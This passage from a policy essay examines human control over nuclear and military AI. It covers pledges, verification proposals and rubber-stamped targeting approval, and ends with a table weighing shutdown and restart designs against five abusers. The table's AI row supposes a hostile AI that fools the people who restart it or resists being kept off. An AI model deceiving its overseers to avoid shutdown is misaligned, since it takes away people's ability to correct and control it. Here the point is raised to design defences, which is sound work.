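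None of the pledges prohibits a force that stops operating when its leader dies, because stopping isn't a use of nuclear weapons. The pledges don't change the incentive to kill the leader.

They also don't settle how much of the decision a human has to make. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) notes that states have not specified which actions are critical enough to stay under human control. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister has said that during the fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian missile carried a nuclear warhead. If a computer made the assessment and an officer had half a minute to approve it, Pakistan could say that a human was in control. The European Leadership Network sets a higher minimum, under which leaders should know when an AI has produced an assessment, be able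 to challenge it, and have the time and authority to ignore it.

*AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Association, November 2026), an article in the association's magazine *Arms Control Today*, argues that human launch authority will mean nothing unless agreements turn that broad principle into operational safeguards. Kimball (2026), who runs the association, gives examples of such safeguards in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. Kimball proposes keeping AI that helps with early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, banning the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, and having nuclear states report regularly to an international group of experts on how they use AI in command systems.

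Inspectors could check a physical separation more easily than a state of mind. *AI Verification*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, proposes that inspectors examine only the parts of a system that AI must not control, such as those governing the use of force. If AI can't control those parts, the system complies, and the owner can keep the rest secret. But it is hard to imagine Russia letting American inspectors examine the launch circuits under Kosvinsky Kamen, and engineers could change the software after a visit. Inspectors also couldn't tell whether an officer would ever reject the computer's advice.

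States can check some of this for themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* urges every nuclear state to review its safeguards with AI in mind. A government might do this even if it trusts no one else, because it has its own reasons to look for a fault that could launch its missiles by mistake. But its rivals would have to trust its account of the results.

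Most pledges cover only nuclear weapons, but Donald Trump and Xi Jinping went further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). As Bessent worded it, the agreement would be satisfied if one person launched a swarm of ten thousand drones, or if a president launched a coup.

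Human approval can also become a formality in ordinary warfare. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says an operator who has to approve a thousand targets in a day is "rubber-stamping". In a twelve-hour shift, that would leave 43 seconds for each target. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, find that human oversight of AI targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran nominally meets the requirement, but that people's readiness to trust computers, political resistance to accountability and the opacity of the systems help to undermine it.

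No pledge on this list covers the port's cranes or a hospital's records. A supplier could threaten to switch them off and still keep a human in the loop, because a person would decide whether to do it.

### Five abusers

The designs in the table below can be combined, so no single one has to work against every abuser. Ready substitutes work well against all five, but they are the most expensive. Letting others restart the system protects people from a leader or a supplier but may help a hostile AI, so an owner who chooses this design should also have a substitute that allows the AI to stay off. Every other design should be combined with a ban on harmful loss responses, because none of them can undo the harm.

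People disagree about how much weight to give the AI row. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that a rogue AI could overthrow governments by military force, but thinks badly controlled military AI is dangerous even if it can do far less than that. Steckler also thinks many of the same measures would help with both risks.

| Abuser | Stop only dangerous functions | Ready substitutes | Restart by others | Three-of-five quorum | Office with successors |
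|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Less to threaten with, but no check on misuse while running | Strong: people can refuse demands | Strong if the others don't answer to the leader | Strong unless the leader appoints the keyholders | Useful: others can remove the leader without a stop |
| Insider | Limits the damage | Strong unless the insider can sabotage both systems | Mixed: more people who could misuse a restart | Strong against one or two insiders | Can backfire if the insider is next in line |
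| Supplier | Useful if essential work runs without the supplier | Strong if another company provides them | Strong if the customer has a working copy | Strong if the supplier controls fewer than three keys | Little effect: the company outlives its staff |
| Rival state | Strong if defences keep running | Strong unless one attack disables both systems | Strong if faster than the attack | Useful: the rival must remove three people | Strong if successors are out of reach |
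| AI | Weak if the remaining functions can do harm | Strong if they don't use the same model: people can leave the AI off | Can backfire: the AI needs to fool only the restarters | Useful if keyholders have separate sources of information | Mixed: less reason to guard one person, but the AI may prefer a successor |
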